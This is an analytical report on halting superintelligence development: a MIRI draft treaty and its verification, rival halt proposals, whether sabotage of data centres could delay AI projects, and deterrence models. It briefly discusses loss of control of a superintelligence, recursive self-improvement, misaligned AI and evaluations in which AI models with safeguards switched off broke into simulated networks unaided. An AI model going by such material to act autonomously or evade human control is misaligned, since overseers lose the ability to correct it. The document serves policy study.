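A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to send its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad or have them disabled under supervision. Scher and colleagues found no precedent for such strict terms. They point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions, so a determined state might refuse to hand anything over. In a stronger version, the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, but Scher and colleagues left this out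 of the main text.

### A medical model, from report to approval

Suppose a laboratory in Canada wants to train a model on medical scans and patient records, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is half the threshold for the ban and fifty times the threshold for requiring permission. At MIRI's price, the run would cost roughly half a million dollars. It would take a year on 16 H100s but about six days on 1,000, so the laboratory rents time at a declared data centre.

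The laboratory has to build a new model, because using the same compute to adapt one that predates the agreement would put it five times over the limit for older models.

Before the run starts, the Canadian government reports it to the technical body and provides the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Patient records are sensitive, so the technical body's staff may read them at the data centre, under supervision and with a log of who saw what, but may not take copies away. They can reject the run if the laboratory won't show them enough.

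American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on the approved list. Both must give written permission, and either can refuse or ask for changes. If the laboratory has invented a new way of training on scans, it must wait for the technical body to add the method to the list. The draft sets no deadline for a decision. In the earlier version, 30 days of silence counted as approval, although the agency could give itself more time.

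Once training begins, the laboratory may make only small changes agreed in advance, and must report them. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model. Other governments may see a summary of the results, but they don't get the model unless its owner agrees.

The technical body can exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe. It could approve a training run of this size by default, or even allow one above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Without a broad exemption, a Canadian hospital project could be held up by a dispute between the United States and China.

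### What stays legal, and what the halt would cost

Most people could carry on using AI much as before. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, including those far above the training limit, and customers could build products with them. Anyone could look for better ways to prompt a model, since the draft doesn't count prompting as training. Hobbyists could keep their gaming computers and train small models.

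When the halt begins matters a lot because existing models stay in use. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, as of August 2025, they didn't think running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Three months later, MIRI noted anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly speeding up development inside AI companies. If, before a halt begins, developers release models that can do AI research by themselves, inspectors will have to check what people use AI for as well as what they train. That would be harder and much more intrusive.

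Scher and colleagues concede several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, while AI companies and financial markets would lose money. The United States would lose its technological lead. Inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computing and track researchers.

One reply to the worry about abuse is that racing could concentrate power far more than a halt would, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. This is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is probably far off, people would be accepting a lot of surveillance now to prevent a danger that might never appear.

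The money at stake makes an agreement harder to reach. Scher compared AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that states agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's value exaggerates the difference, but AI companies clearly have more to lose than the chemical makers did.

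Keeping the chips could also make a breakout much faster. If states instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a faster breakout to preserve the benefits of today's AI, and rely on inspectors to notice in time.

### Getting into a halt and out of it

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to agree to all this at once. They sketch one route, which they call hypothetical rather than a recommendation. It begins with the American and Chinese leaders jointly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries also start tracking chips and sharing limited information about them.

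Next, officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before major training runs. After that, the two governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The limits become binding only when the full agreement takes effect. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could make governments act faster.

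A step-by-step approach would let each side test whether inspections work before its security depends on them. However, Scher pointed out that a government expecting inspectors in a year could use that time to build a secret data centre. AI would also keep improving during the talks, which is a serious problem for a plan that needs to start before AI can do its own research.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The 2026 version of Scher and colleagues' paper quotes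 a statement with similar conditions, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support.

The scientific condition may be hard to meet because researchers would have to build a track record without the more powerful systems they were trying to make safe. The draft does allow exemptions for safety tests, which may matter most here. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because an AI weak enough to be safe might not be able to solve the problem. They think even a five-year pause might be too short.

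The draft provides for a review every three years, but any change to the agreement needs the council's consensus. If American scientists were satisfied and Chinese scientists were not, China could keep the halt in place, and vice versa.

### Other designs for a halt

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would start with their own laws and institutions, then build international ones so that geopolitical rivalry doesn't cause the system to collapse. A willing government could act without waiting for a treaty, but it would face the risks of halting alone until others followed. Scher and colleagues would instead start with the agreement between the United States and China, and they leave the length of the halt open.

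*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow far more development than MIRI's draft. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap and about fifteen times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. It also proposes limiting how fast a model can run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft has no general limit on running speed. Security features built into the chips would enforce both caps, so Aguirre expects that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate.

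Aguirre's proposal does not include a research ban like MIRI's. Developers working below the caps would still need licences for powerful systems and would face strict liability for any that combined high capability, broad skills and autonomy. The proposal would be cheaper and less intrusive than MIRI's, but it relies on a much bolder guess about how much compute is safe. Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms might require lower caps or make the caps largely irrelevant.

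The two plans also start differently. *Example implementation of a gate closure*, an appendix to the essay, describes the US government first asking companies to stop any training above the cap, then urging other countries to do the same and warning that it may lift the pause if they refuse. The United States would take the first step alone, but it would give up much less under a cap this high than under MIRI's limits.

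## Could sabotage actually stop a superintelligence project?

Inspectors and saboteurs both need to know where the chips are, but saboteurs also have to disable them for long enough to seriously delay the project. An attack could close a data centre for a year but delay the project by only a few weeks if the developer has saved its work and can continue elsewhere. Deterrence depends on the delay to the project, which is much harder to estimate than the damage to the site.

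### Large sites and weak security

AI data centres have become very big targets. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's site in Papillion held it with the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips. By June 2025, a site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle had reached the equivalent of 300,000. Satellites can easily spot buildings like these, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles.

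A state could build its datacenter underground to protect it from physical attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and so would enlarging the site later. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, and building underground would not fix the weak security that lets in hackers and disloyal employees.

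The lost time may matter more than the money because the field is growing so fast. Suppose a state designs a buried site to match today's largest, and burying it adds three years. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest above ground will be about 35 times bigger than the buried one by the time it opens. Growth may well slow before then, but the threat of missiles could still delay a cautious developer even if no one fires any.

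The supply of chips is another weak point, since so much of it runs through one Taiwanese company. The kind of blockade Hendrycks and Khoja describe would take a while to have an effect, because the chips already in data centres would keep working and developers could finish the training runs they had started. But their computing capacity would stop growing. If a developer had expected to double its capacity every seven months, a year without new chips would leave it with less than a third of what it had planned. The attacker would suffer too if its own companies used the same chips, as many Chinese companies do.

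### Why a project could recover

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, partly because hardware often fails. This limits how much work an attacker can destroy. If hackers corrupt a three-month training run and engineers notice after two weeks, the engineers can go back to the last good copy. They lose those two weeks, plus the time it takes to find the fault and remove the intruders.

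MIRI adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice serious interference before the run ended. Hendrycks and colleagues expect covert attacks to pass for ordinary bugs. Both could be right about different attacks. Engineers might miss an attack that makes a model slightly worse, but that wouldn't stop a superintelligence project. The more damage an attack does, the sooner someone is likely to investigate.

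Even Stuxnet disabled only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI. That fits the common estimate of 1,000 machines out of roughly 9,000 at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced them and later installed more. A worm might be even less effective against AI chips, since they come in several designs and different companies run them. Operators who saw hardware failing could also switch off the power before the damage spread.

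Losing 11% of its computing capacity would hardly slow an AI developer that could still buy chips. If its capacity doubled every seven months, it would make up the loss in about five weeks. An attacker would have to destroy half the developer's capacity to set it back by seven months.

However, a cyberattack may be able to do more damage than Stuxnet did. The security researcher Ralph Langner, who analysed the worm's code, concluded in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that its makers could have caused much more damage but chose to wear out Iran's centrifuges slowly so that Iran wouldn't notice. A state that no longer cared about secrecy could be less restrained, but an overt attack would carry a greater risk of retaliation.

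Wildeford and Delaney point out that the developer can also move its training to other sites or spread it across several. Spreading out training is still difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data, but running a finished model across several sites is much easier. The effect of an attack therefore depends on when it happens during an intelligence recursion. Early on, an attack on one big training site might deprive the developer of the model it needs. Once thousands of copies of that model are doing research, they could continue on whatever chips remained, though with fewer for experiments.

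People have explored these possibilities in tabletop exercises, where players take the roles of governments and companies in an AI crisis. MIRI's David Abecassis reports that in two such games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides slowed down but kept going. As of April 2025, he hadn't come across a scenario in which even missile strikes halted AI development.

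These games are weak evidence of how much damage sabotage would do. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small, and somebody has to decide the effect of an attack when writing the rules or refereeing a move. A finding that sabotage delays a project by a few months therefore reflects what the organisers already believed. The games are more useful for showing what people might try.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

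Iran attacked large commercial data centres in 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began bombing it at the end of February. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

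During a later truce, AWS expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. The same outlet's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles also struck the Bahrain site. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is one or more data centres meant to survive another zone's failure. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) notes that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones at once, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand.

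AWS is replacing the equipment but hasn't said when it will finish. Most of its customers restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to an AWS statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

So the strikes did lasting damage to the buildings but much less to the work inside them. That supports the critics of sabotage, but a superintelligence project would be harder to move than an ordinary business. AWS's customers needed fairly common machines, and Amazon had plenty in other countries. A developer that had lost several hundred thousand AI chips would need to find a similar number in one place, but the few sites that large are already busy. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, stressed to Haranas how scarce AI computing capacity is. The developer would probably have to interrupt other work,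 such as serving customers, to continue its main project.

The attacks also changed at least one government's building plans. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single ten-square-mile site near Abu Dhabi, but was revising the plan because of the war, six people familiar with it told Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites. Supporters of MAIM want states to avoid this kind of hardening. If other countries do the same as the UAE, the first successful strikes on data centres will have made later strikes harder.

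### Bombing nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes provide a longer record of what happens after a strike. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared Iraq would use to make plutonium for weapons. The raid succeeded as a military operation, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

The raid's effect on Iraq's pursuit of a bomb is less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons capability before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein's government set up a secret weapons programme, turned to enriching uranium and hid the work from inspectors. By the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq was much closer to a bomb than Israel or the United States had realised. Defenders of the raid reply that ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. Nobody knows how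 long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, if it did, because that depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

The more recent strikes on Iran have a similar problem. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with attacks on Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment suggested the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran had over 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the strikes, and international inspectors couldn't verify where it was in the months afterward. Eight months after the American strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

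Only the United States had conventional bombs heavy enough to threaten Fordow, Iran's buried enrichment plant, so depth protects a site from most attackers. But a large data centre would be harder to protect by burying it, because it needs far more electricity and cooling, and some of the equipment for both has to be outside, where an attacker can reach it.

In some ways, an AI project would be easier to restore than Iran's nuclear program. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places for almost nothing, whereas Iran couldn't copy its enriched uranium. An American company could also order more chips, while Iran had to make or smuggle its centrifuges under sanctions. An attack on an AI project would probably destroy more of the equipment than the bombing of Iran did, but less of the accumulated progress.

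Osirak also suggests that a state may try harder after an attack. If a government had left superintelligence to private companies, a missile strike on one of their data centres could persuade it to take over the work, fund it generously and hide it, which might outweigh the benefit of a few months' delay.

### Does AI now favour the attacker?

Hacking a project is less drastic than bombing it, and AI is making hackers more capable. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and AISI hadn't planted any way in. In April the best available model had only just beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network.

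In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempted attacks. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

Some of the test's conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. This matters less for sabotage by a government than for ordinary crime, since a government could use its own model without safeguards. More importantly, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A frontier AI company that expected foreign sabotage would have people and software looking for intruders all the time.

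The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a 100% success rate at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored only 52% on evasion, which covers getting past security defences, barely above its predecessor's 51%. It also failed to break into fully hardened targets. Covert sabotage requires both breaking in and staying hidden, and these results suggest that AI has so far helped attackers more with breaking in.

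Progress is fast enough that these limits may not last. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can do reliably, measured by how long they take human experts, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes newer models that have beaten the faster trend.

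Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The company closest to superintelligence also gets the best new model first, while the state that most wants to sabotage it is likely to be behind. That lag could matter a lot, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the network that GPT-6 Astra broke into every time. The best Chinese open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, though China could make up some of that gap with skilled human hackers or by stealing a better model.

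At present, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders, mainly because AI companies haven't secured their networks as well as they could. But breaking in wouldn't be enough to stop a project. Even a perfect hacker would have to destroy or corrupt every saved copy of the model, including any kept offline, and the developer would usually still have its chips afterwards.

### American and Chinese targets

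Sabotage would affect the two leading countries very differently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in early 2025, about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance was located in the United States and 15% in China. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so an attacker couldn't reach all of their work by striking China.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, updated November 2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, which makes it about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts it at roughly 7% of the capacity of the current leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents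 in early 2028, which would be less than half of what the New Carlisle site had in June 2025.

China would also find it harder to replace what it lost. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits how many of these chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

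An American attack on a few Chinese sites could therefore do damage that lasts for years. A Chinese attack would be harder, because China would have to hit many sites at about the same time to stop the United States as a whole. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX all have very large sites, several of which have held the capacity record in the past two years. If China destroyed only the leading company's main data centre, that company might rent space from a competitor, or a competitor might reach superintelligence instead.

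Deterrence by sabotage is harder because the project that most needs deterring is probably in the United States, the country best able to absorb an attack. That advantage would be smaller if superintelligence turned out to need one enormous site that nobody could quickly replace.

### How much delay is plausible

Nobody has openly sabotaged a frontier AI project, so any estimate of how long sabotage would delay one has to rely on partly similar cases. The ranges below are rough judgements for a leading American project that still has money and political support.

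| Attack | Plausible delay | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of training | Weeks to a few months | How long engineers take to notice, and whether clean copies survive |
| Overt cyberattack on power or cooling | Days to several months | Whether the attack breaks equipment or only shuts it down |
| Missiles or drones against one large site | A few months | How much computing the developer can find elsewhere |
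| Strikes on most large sites, with chip supplies cut off | A year or more, perhaps several | How fast the country can rebuild and get new chips |

A series of the milder attacks might slow a project more than any single one. But the defender would learn from each attack and could replace weak software, dismiss suspect staff and keep better backups, so later attacks would probably achieve less.

A delay of a few months could still be valuable. The American lead over China was about three months on one measure in December 2026, so a delay that long might let China catch up. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If the main worry is that one country will dominate the rest, delaying the leader may be enough.

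Sabotage does much less to prevent loss of control of a superintelligence. Slowing the leader by three months could leave two countries racing side by side, each with less time to be careful. People would be safer only if someone used the extra months to solve safety problems or negotiate.

During an intelligence recursion, each month of delay matters more, but rivals have less time to cause a delay. If progress is ten times faster than normal, a one-month interruption sets the leader back by ten months of ordinary progress. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months to years. If those projections are right, a prepared attacker could strike more than once. If the recursion took only weeks, the attacker might get only one attempt, and covert sabotage that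 takes weeks to work would be too slow.

Hacking could plausibly delay a leading project by months. To hold it up for years, a rival would probably need to bomb data centres across the United States and cut off their supply of chips, which would mean war with a nuclear-armed country.

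## Would threats of sabotage keep the peace or lead to war?

If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out. A threat that is too weak to deter a rival can still give both sides a reason to fight. Hacking would probably delay a leading American project by only months, so MAIM could turn out to be this kind of threat. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

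1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can tell when its rival crosses the line.
3. That state can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes the state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes the state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's leaders take costs and benefits into account.

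Abecassis illustrates deterrence with American efforts to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but everyone would recognise an invasion, and China couldn't seize the island by force without one. The doubts are mostly about whether the United States would fight and whether the consequences would be severe enough to deter China, whereas with MAIM the red line itself is also in doubt.

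### A red line in AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. A company may legitimately run thousands of AI agents that write software, and it could switch the same agents to designing their successors. A rival would then have to notice the change, be sure of it and attack before the project got too far ahead.

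An earlier line, such as one against building any model capable of running a recursion, would leave more time. But a developer trying to make the best programming model will probably also make one that is better at AI research, even unintentionally. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can often make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, partly by interpreting engineers' conversations overheard by spies.

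A state can also approach a line gradually by "salami slicing", taking what it wants in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. AI companies may do this without any plan to deceive, by automating their research a little more each month.

This already seems to be happening. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. METR also warned that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Measuring them would be even harder for a rival government, which would mainly want to know about unreleased models.

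AI is still much weaker at coming up with research ideas. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents took on the research questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

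On this evidence, nobody has publicly shown full recursive self-improvement, yet AI already does much of the work it would require. It is hard to say when AI stopped helping engineers and began replacing them. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated, from 0 to 5, how far current systems automate each one. A state could in theory threaten to attack when the total score reached a set number, but it would struggle to convince anyone that a one-point increase justified a missile strike.

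Waiting for full autonomy may also be a mistake. Suppose human labour is the only thing holding research back, and AI does its share of the work instantly. Research would then go twice as fast if AI did half the work, five times as fast if it did 80%, and ten times as fast if it did 90%. A company whose staff still did a tenth of the work could fit a decade of progress into a year without running a "fully autonomous" project. Real speedups would be smaller, because researchers also wait for computers, but a developer could get much of the benefit while keeping a few people involved.

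### Can a vague threat deter?

Defenders of MAIM don't think the line has to be exact. In American cyber deterrence, for example, nobody knows how destructive an attack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often rely on loose words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney notes that no NATO country has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before NATO shot it down, but that Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew NATO would do nothing.

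Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack at "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, and they want governments to keep discussing how each would respond to particular developments. If talks fail, a mild attack can serve as a warning. China would presumably hack a training run long before it considered anything worse, so the United States would have time to learn what China objected to.

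The NATO comparison leaves out how much a party gives up by staying away from the line. Russia loses little by keeping its aircraft out of NATO airspace. An AI company that wanted to stay well clear of a vague line might have to stop improving its models while its competitors carried on, so it would have a strong reason to assume the line was further away. A government that had already tolerated ten small steps would also find it harder to object to the next one.

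Ambiguity therefore mainly reduces the need to explain the line. It doesn't help a state find out how far its rival has got, and demanding inspections that might settle this runs into the circularity described earlier. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps warns that ambiguity in the period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. If the threatening state is also unsure where its own line is, a frightened leader may end up deciding that in the middle of a crisis.

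### Would anyone carry it out?

A rival also has to believe that the threatening state would act. MAIM's weakest threat, hacking, is the most believable because states already hack one another all the time. Missile strikes on American or Chinese soil are harder to believe, since few leaders would want to order them. Rehman and colleagues doubt the severe threat altogether. In Mazarr's summary, they argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

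Delaney gives several reasons why China might hesitate. The United States might have promised in advance to retaliate, and it might see an attack on its AI infrastructure as the start of a much larger conflict, because that infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces. China might also think it could catch up by stealing the leader's model. American leaders might not take a Chinese warning seriously, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The threat could be more convincing if China escalated one step at a time, or if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan, since strikes on data centres would then seem less extraordinary.

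If better security made hacking and covert sabotage ineffective, only missile threats would be left. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a well-funded project could have large numbers of AIs fixing its software flaws, while better surveillance caught spies and saboteurs. A state with weak hackers might run out of milder options while others still had plenty, and it might then see a missile strike as its only way to survive.

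Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. To keep its threat believable, the state considers firing missiles at the site. They also recall a worry from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. A government could agree with every part of MAIM and still end up at war because an official or company didn't understand that a new training run would look like a provocation.

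Time pressure could make leaders more willing to attack when they know little. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state could prevent an attack once it had superintelligence, so its rivals couldn't wait to be certain before attacking. They predict that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This prediction may be too bleak if superintelligence arrives years after the first warning signs, but it is much more plausible if each government thinks it has only a few weeks to act.

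Delaney's estimate, described earlier, gives MAIM about a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) of delaying AI development by at least six months. The same numbers imply that if China seriously disrupted American AI, there would be a 40% chance of the United States refusing to back down. The chance of both happening is 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The United States might respond only by moving its work to safer sites, but this is the scenario in which a war would be most likely to start. Delaney treats the three premises as largely independent, though noting that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

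### Is the threat bigger than the prize?

Even a believable threat may not be worth obeying. An earlier RAND model treats the decision to speed up AGI development as a trade-off between the benefits of developing it first and the risks. The illustration below applies a similar trade-off to sabotage, using invented numbers.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, holding back is worth 30, and losing its project to sabotage is worth nothing. If sabotage has a probability *p* of stopping the project, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. That is less than 30 only if *p* is above 0.70, so a threat that relies on denial alone must be more than 70% likely to work to deter the state.

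Suppose the attacker adds a punishment, so that the state also loses 50 if it is stopped. Racing is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p*, and the state holds back once *p* is above about 0.47. The punishment lets a rival with much weaker sabotage deter the same state.

If a state values winning at *W*, holding back at *H* and being punished at −*C*, it holds back when *p*, the chance that it is punished instead of winning, is greater than (*W* − *H*) / (*W* + *C*). The result depends heavily on how much its leaders value holding back.

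| Value of holding back | Chance of being stopped needed, denial only | With a punishment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, because the rival will probably race anyway | 90% | 60% |
| 30, as in the main example | 70% | 47% |
| 60, because the rival shares the benefits of AI | 40% | 27% |

Making restraint more attractive reduces the success rate that denial needs by at least as much as threatening a punishment does. If holding back is worth 60, denial alone needs to work only 40% of the time, compared with 47% in the main example with punishment. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share benefits. A threat also works better if the state believes its rival will hold back too, because it then has less to fear from stopping.

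For a state that wants to dominate the world, *p* is the chance that sabotage costs it the lead, which isn't quite the chance that an attack succeeds. A project that loses three months may still win if its lead is six months, but could lose the race if its lead is only three. For a state worried about loss of control, sabotage has to keep the project from finishing at all, which is harder.

The size of the prize matters even more. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible gain as lasting dominance over every other country. If winning is worth 1,000 instead of 100, denial alone has to work 97% of the time to deter a state. Adding the same punishment of 50 lowers this only to about 92%. To lower it to 47%, the punishment would have to be about 1,080, more than the prize itself. Abecassis' main worry about MAIM is that the more decisive its supporters say superintelligence would be, the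 more terrible a threat they need to stop a state that wants it.

A state may have reason to value winning less than this. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a rival could steal the winner's model and that recursive self-improvement might leave nobody in control. If these risks reduced the value of winning from 100 to 70, denial would have to work only 57% of the time to deter the state, instead of 70%. A government that understands the risk of losing control should therefore be easier to deter, though it would probably be less inclined to race in the first place.

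Punishment makes war more likely because it harms things the victim cares about besides its AI project. If sabotage only ruins a training run, the victim has lost money and time, but if it also blacks out a city, the victim has a strong reason to hit back, and its retaliation gives the attacker a strong reason to do the same.

Threatening punishment also leaves the attacker with a bad choice if deterrence fails. Suppose the real chance of being stopped is 60%, but the racing state thinks it is 40%. A punishment of 50 would deter the state if it knew the real chance, but because of its mistake, it races. The attacker must then either carry out the punishment and risk a war, or reveal that it was bluffing. A rival that expects a bluff is also harder to deter. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the punishment would follow, the punishment it expects falls to 25 on average, and the chance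 of being stopped needed to deter it rises from 47% to 56%.

Leaders don't make decisions like this with a formula. Abecassis notes that a cautious leader might hold back even if racing looked slightly better on paper, for fear of the large chance of wasting a huge investment. But leaders might also gamble because they assumed the worst about their rival or faced pressure at home. In the United States, private companies do most of the work, and the government might let them carry on for fear that intervening would end its chance of winning.

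*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from RAND, models the rivalry in more detail as a game. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, meaning the outcome that the players mostly settle into, but the possibility of preemptive strikes makes it less stable. When the game includes shared dangers that build up over time, including misuse and misaligned AI, the players may have reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of the technology. The model gives some support to the idea that rivals will sabotage each other by default, but mutual sabotage could just as well mean a long, hostile race as a peaceful standoff.

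### What makes a preventive attack likely

The comparison between threat and prize changes if a leader attacks first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which competition over AGI might lead to preventive war. They concluded that the chance of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

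MAIM's usual example, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader before it can pull away, is the less likely case. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that people should also worry about a leader attacking a rival that is catching up. A leader may be more likely to attack because a state with AGI would have better weapons and less fear of retaliation. A weaker state might want to stop the leader more urgently but have no good way to do it.

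The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four factors that affect leaders' decision to attack: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they will end up in conflict with the rival anyway (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Two of these are reasons against attacking the United States today, because hacking would probably delay its AI development by only months and serious bombing would risk nuclear war.

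The other two depend more on what leaders believe. An attack is most likely if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be quick and the first state will keep its lead. If AI spreads gradually through the economy and the armed forces, a state that falls behind may think it has time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become could help leaders prepare but could also make them more likely to attack.

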